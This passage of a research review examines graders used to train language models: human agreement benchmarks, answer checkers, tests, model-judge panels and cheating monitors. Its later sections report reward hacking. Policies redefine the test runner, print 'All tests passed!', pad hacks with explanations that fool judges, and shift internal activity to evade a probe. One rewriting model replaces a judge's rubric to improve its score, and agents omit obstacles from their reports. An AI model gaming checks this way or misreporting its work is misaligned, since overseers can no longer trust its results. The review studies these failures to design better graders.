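Some work has no tests or answer key, and people's judgments are the only standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined one such task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

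At first, the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% on the scores they felt strongly confident about. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated human agreement on these pairs at 77% by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher who had not taken part in the same discussion.

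In August 2026, the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were then among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking is unreliable.

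If a judge picks the better proposal 60% of the time and its errors are random, its J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At 77%, J would be 0.54. Training with the weaker judge could still make slow progress. But Fable 5's errors do not look random. It agreed with the researchers on 69% (about 51) of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. That leaves only about 4 agreements among the 18 pairs that answered the same question, where guessing would give about 9. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question. A policy trained against such a judge might learn to write proposals that follow the question closely but are otherwise weak.

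The benchmark shows that these models disagreed with experienced researchers, but nobody carried out the proposals, so it cannot show how often the researchers were right about which would succeed. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little computation and could not search the web.

### Whether each grader has its own pattern of errors

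Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a grader accepts or rejects too much depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type. Answer checkers do not always reject too much, and tests, model judges and hurried people do not always accept too much.

In one audit of answer checkers, researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four setups of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and two setups of the same software disagreed on about half. All of these checkers compared a final answer with a key. The checker for Helff and colleagues' train puzzles also followed fixed rules, but it tested only whether each train had the right label, so it accepted lists of names.

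Tests can err in either direction too. They usually err by accepting wrong programs, but most of the tests that language models wrote in the SWE-bench audit rejected the reference solution. A model that writes a test may mistake a detail of one solution for a requirement, and people make the same mistake. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. Careful screening seems to help. Human reviewers screened SWE-bench Verified to remove such tests, and when METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues, they found a valid change for only one of the issues.

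Adding tests can also introduce errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, only about half of the programs that passed the small suite and failed the larger one were wrong.

Model judges err mostly by accepting wrong responses, but the mathematical reward model mentioned earlier erred mainly by rejecting right ones. Its testers had created the wrong responses artificially, which may have made them easier to spot. Human graders also vary in strictness. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted many wrong answers, while METR's maintainers rejected 32% of changes that their own projects had once merged.

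These cases suggest that a grader rejects good work when its standard is narrower than the quality it is meant to measure, and accepts bad work when its standard is looser. A single test suite can be too narrow because it requires one exact error message, and also too loose because it tries only three inputs.

The idea that each grader has its own pattern of errors holds up better for the kind of bad work it accepts than for the direction of its errors. The kind of bad work is more predictable because it depends on what the grader cannot observe. Tests of a program's output, for example, cannot penalize unreadable code, no matter who wrote the tests.

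Rad and colleagues found that false positives harmed training more than false negatives did when J was the same, which is a reason to prefer rule-based checkers where they work. Gupta and Joshi add that replacing a checker with a judge is dangerous only if the policy can learn to trigger the judge's false positives. The third judge in *From Accuracy to Robustness* raised accuracy without any sign of exploitation.

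A grader's error rates can also change as the policy improves. Answer checkers reject more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It accepted the other 83% of the strong model's wrong answers, so J would be positive only if it rejected fewer than 17% of right ones. The judge rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. These figures come from comparing different models and problems, and nobody has measured this shift directly during training.

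The table gives the most common pattern for each grader.

| Grader | Usual direction of error | Typical accepted error | Who notices it | How it changes as the policy improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Rejects right answers in unexpected forms | A right final answer reached through faulty steps | A judge or person who reads the working | It rejects more right answers as the answers become more complicated |
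| Unit tests | Accept wrong programs, unless they demand one particular solution | Code that fits the tested inputs, or that works but is hard to maintain | A judge or expert who reads the code, or tests of a different kind | Little change on short tasks, but shortcuts spread if they work on many tasks |
| Model judge with an answer key | Accepts wrong answers | A lone symbol, a stock opening or gibberish | An answer checker or almost any reader | False positives can surge once the policy finds a trick |
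| Model judge with a rubric | Gives credit for criteria that the response only partly meets | A long answer that nearly meets the criteria and contains scattered false claims | A stronger judge for the criteria, a specialist with enough time for the facts | Undeserved credit grows with a weak judge and stays fairly steady with a strong one |
| Human raters with little time | Accept wrong answers | A confident, polished or agreeable answer with an error that takes time to check | Tests for programs, an answer key or unhurried experts for other work | Errors can become more convincing if raters lack the facts, but the effect is unclear if they have them |

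## Combining graders: when one covers another's blind spot

In the invented date-range task, each wrong answer fooled one grader but would have failed with another, which suggests using more than one. A second grader helps if it rejects wrong answers that the first one accepts. It must also keep rejecting them once its verdict counts toward the reward, because the policy can learn to fool any grader that gives reward.

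### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two graders each accept 10% of wrong answers, and an answer earns reward only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of wrong answers get through. If their mistakes are correlated, the share is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = a^2 + r\,a(1-a)$$

Here a is each grader's false positive rate, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If a is 10% and r is 0.5, both graders pass 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of wrong answers. The second grader then removes less than half of the first one's false positives, compared with nine tenths if their mistakes were independent.

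Requiring both graders to agree also rejects more correct answers. If each grader rejects 10% of correct answers, the pair rejects 19% when their mistakes are independent and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Youden's index, J, is 0.80 for a single grader and for the pair in both cases, so requiring agreement only replaces false positives with false negatives. That can still be worthwhile, since Rad and colleagues found that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

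Accepting an answer if either grader accepts it has the opposite effect, and whether this helps depends on how many right answers the first grader rejects. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker described earlier accepted no wrong answers and had a J of 0.896, while the model judge accepted about a third of wrong answers. If their mistakes on right answers were independent, letting the judge overturn the checker's rejections would cut the share of right answers lost from 10.4% to 1.7%, but J would fall to about 0.65 because the judge would accept so many wrong answers. Outside mathematics, though, one checker accepted only 47% of right answers. If it accepted no wrong answers, adding the same judge would raise J from 0.47 to about 0.58.

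### Nine judges, two votes

Developers often try to make model judges more reliable by having several of them vote. If the mistakes of n judges have an average correlation of r, their vote carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6 votes.

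| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the nine-judge vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, another set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

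The vote did no better than the best judge, though a developer needs the correct answers to identify that judge. On the main set, the vote was still about 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

Unanimous agreement among the judges was weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs in the main set, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli asked the judges to reason before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.456.

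Some of the shared mistakes on sentence pairs may be defensible, because people often disagreed about those pairs too. But the judges had even fewer effective votes when they chose between two responses, a task with fixed right answers. A larger limitation is that no policy was trained against this panel. Training could make the judges' errors more correlated, since a policy gains most from wrong answers that the whole panel accepts.

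### Calling a second grader only when the first falls short

A developer can also use the second grader only where the first is known to be weak. In the following designs, the second grader also makes mistakes, unlike the trusted checker that Egashira and colleagues used at intervals.

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, so *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that compares only the rejected answers with the key and can overturn a rejection. Early in training, the checker found no right answer among the eight responses to about half of the prompts, while larger models grading the same responses found none for only 35%. So on about 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem but would have learned nothing from it.

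With the small model's help, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for one Qwen policy and 2.8 for another, while training took about 6% longer. But nearly all of the first policy's gain came from a 10-point improvement on one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues had built from problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. Its accuracy on the other three changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. The researchers had also chosen training problems on which the checker tends to fail, so the benefit on ordinary problems may be smaller.

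This design may add false positives, because the small model's approval is enough to earn the reward. Gupta and Joshi note that its false positive rate is unreported. The risk is real, since the hybrid grader that led a policy to submit single brackets worked the same way.

A checker can also leave a policy with nothing to learn by correctly rejecting every response in a group. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a process reward model, or step judge, only for these groups. Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Training then favors steps whose credit is above the group's average, so the policy can learn from its more promising failed attempts.

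The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy performed under different arrangements. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 24.8% |
| Step judge alone, one score per response | 10.0% |
| Step judge alone, credit for each step | 21.7% |
| Checker, with one score per response from the step judge when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
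| Checker, with credit for each step when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit came from not using the step judge on groups that the checker could tell apart. The study's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, VeriGate beat the checker alone by 3.0 for this policy and 1.6 for one with 7 billion parameters. Most of the smaller policy's gain came from one set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

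The design takes extra time because a 7-billion-parameter judge has to run whenever every attempt at a problem fails, which is common. Before training, the smaller policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, one of the training sets, and on 82.9% of those in a harder set. On harder problems, more of the training signal therefore comes from the judge, which is the less reliable grader.

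Every response in these groups has a wrong final answer, so the step judge can reward only wrong responses, and the checker cannot correct it. Agrawal and colleagues show that a trick has no effect if it raises the credit of every step in the group by the same amount. But a step's credit includes all later scores, so a trick that raised every step's score equally would add more credit to early steps and long responses. A trick that only some of the responses use could also be rewarded. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the step judge's biases can affect training on these prompts.

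### Proving the most popular answer

When problems have no answer key, a common substitute is to reward whichever answer the policy gives most often, but then a frequent mistake earns reward and becomes more frequent. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof check. The policy writes eight responses, and a separate system translates the most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean. If the proof succeeds, the responses with that answer earn the reward.

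The two graders should complement each other well, because errors in translating a problem have little to do with how popular an answer is. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the proof system accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for a model judge. But the proof system accepted 88.0% of the right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks after training.

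| Source of reward | Qwen3, 1.7B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.56% | 31.53% | 43.90% |
| Most common answer, if proved | 35.40% | 31.85% | 43.90% |
| Model judge | 33.98% | 30.88% | 41.61% |
| Most common answer, unchecked | 32.64% | 30.92% | 41.42% |

The proof system runs only once per group of eight responses, which limits computation, but it works only for problems that it can state formally. A failed proof may mean that the answer is wrong, or that the system couldn't translate or prove a right one. When a proof fails, Chen and colleagues slightly penalize the most common answer and favor the more popular of the others. This keeps the policy learning but may reward an unchecked wrong answer. Giving no reward in these cases lowered the averages by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

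Another comparison in the study is a reason not to read much into differences of that size. One variant rewarded the most common answer even when the proof failed. Under the study's formula, this is the same as rewarding the most common answer without checking a proof, yet the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.16% with the variant and 41.42% without the proof step. Either the runs differed in some other way or results vary a lot between runs.

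### Checks that overrule a judge

Simple mechanical checks can also limit the damage a judge does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise its score. An early prototype was meant to bring a judge's ratings of software closer to human ratings. The rewriting model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing ratings. The prototype filled in a default rating of 3 for each missing one, which happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the prototype kept the placeholder.

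In the later design, a rewrite must pass a set of mechanical checks and then be approved by a judge, who can't override a failed check. The system keeps the rewrite only if the measured pass rate does not fall. The checks use few resources and run first, so the judge doesn't have to read broken proposals. They remove errors such as malformed output but don't test whether an instruction makes sense, so that still depends on the judge.

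The checks can add errors too. The default rating of 3, for example, was a bad mechanical rule. Wahi also notes that rejected proposals go back to the rewriting model with the reasons, for up to three attempts, which can teach it to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Wahi's field report is about rewriting prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Penalties for detected cheating

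A monitor checks for cheating and takes away reward when it detects any. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3.0. The model could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests, and without a monitor it learned to do so in every run on the standard set of problems.

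Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time, makes its mistakes at random and deducts 3.0 from every response it flags. A hack then earns 3.5 minus an average penalty of 2.7, or 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns more: 0.5 + 1.05, minus an average penalty of 0.3 for mistaken flags, or 1.25. If honest attempts succeeded only 20% of the time, as they did before training, they would also earn just 0.8. This may be one reason why models that trained on easier problems hacked less often, both with and without a monitor.

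Real monitors did worse than simulated ones because their mistakes followed patterns. Wong and colleagues tried a model judge and a probe that reads the policy's internal activity, and most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random mistakes did as well or better, even where the real monitors had been more accurate before training.

A second judge might not have helped much. In three of the runs, the judge that gave the penalties became 43% less accurate, and three judges not used in training became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same responses. The judges' errors were correlated, and the policy had learned to exploit a weakness they largely shared.

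Wong and colleagues got better results when they used a stronger judge, set it to flag more responses, and made the training problems easier. In a medical chat task that gave partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved judge reduced such agreement to the level seen in training without that loophole, with no loss of performance. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge fully suppressed invented facts, while an improved probe reduced them only slightly.

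Monitors can also harm training, because they sometimes penalize honest work and a heavy penalty can dominate what the policy learns. With the heaviest penalties, scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up giving wrong answers. Leaving flagged responses out of training was gentler than penalizing them. It stopped the policy from learning to shift its internal activity to evade the probe, though the policy still found hacks that the probe had missed from the start. All these results come from one small model that did not write out its reasoning.

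### Work with two parts

A coding agent usually delivers a program and a message about what it did. If tests grade the program and a judge grades the message, both can get high marks even when the message is misleading. The tests don't check the message, and the judge may not have a record of what the agent did.

Suppose an agent can't find a data file that it needs for one of its checks. It finishes the program without that check and passes every test. Half of the reward comes from the tests and half from a judge's score for the agent's message about its work. The judge gives 0.6 to a message that mentions the missing file, because the work sounds unfinished, and 0.9 to one that leaves it out. The honest agent earns 0.80 in total and the silent one 0.95, so training favors omitting the problem. Better tests would not change this if the program is the same in both cases. A grader that compared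 the message with a log of the agent's actions could penalize the omission, although it might also teach the agent to list every trivial difficulty.

The text can also help bad code pass. In the monitoring experiment, Wong and colleagues compared hacks from runs with and without the judge's penalties. An explanation followed the code in 5% of the hacks from runs without penalties and 29% of those from runs with them. The share of hacks with labeled printouts of test cases rose from 5% to 21%, and some programs simply printed "All tests passed!". The judge was slightly more likely to miss hacks with these features. Showing a judge the code without the surrounding text and comments might make these tricks less effective.

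Recent models sometimes leave out important information. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Nobody has traced these omissions to a particular grader. They could come from model judges or human raters rewarding tidy messages, from the examples the models learned from, or from a poor sense of what the user needs to know. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models can often report such obstacles when told to.
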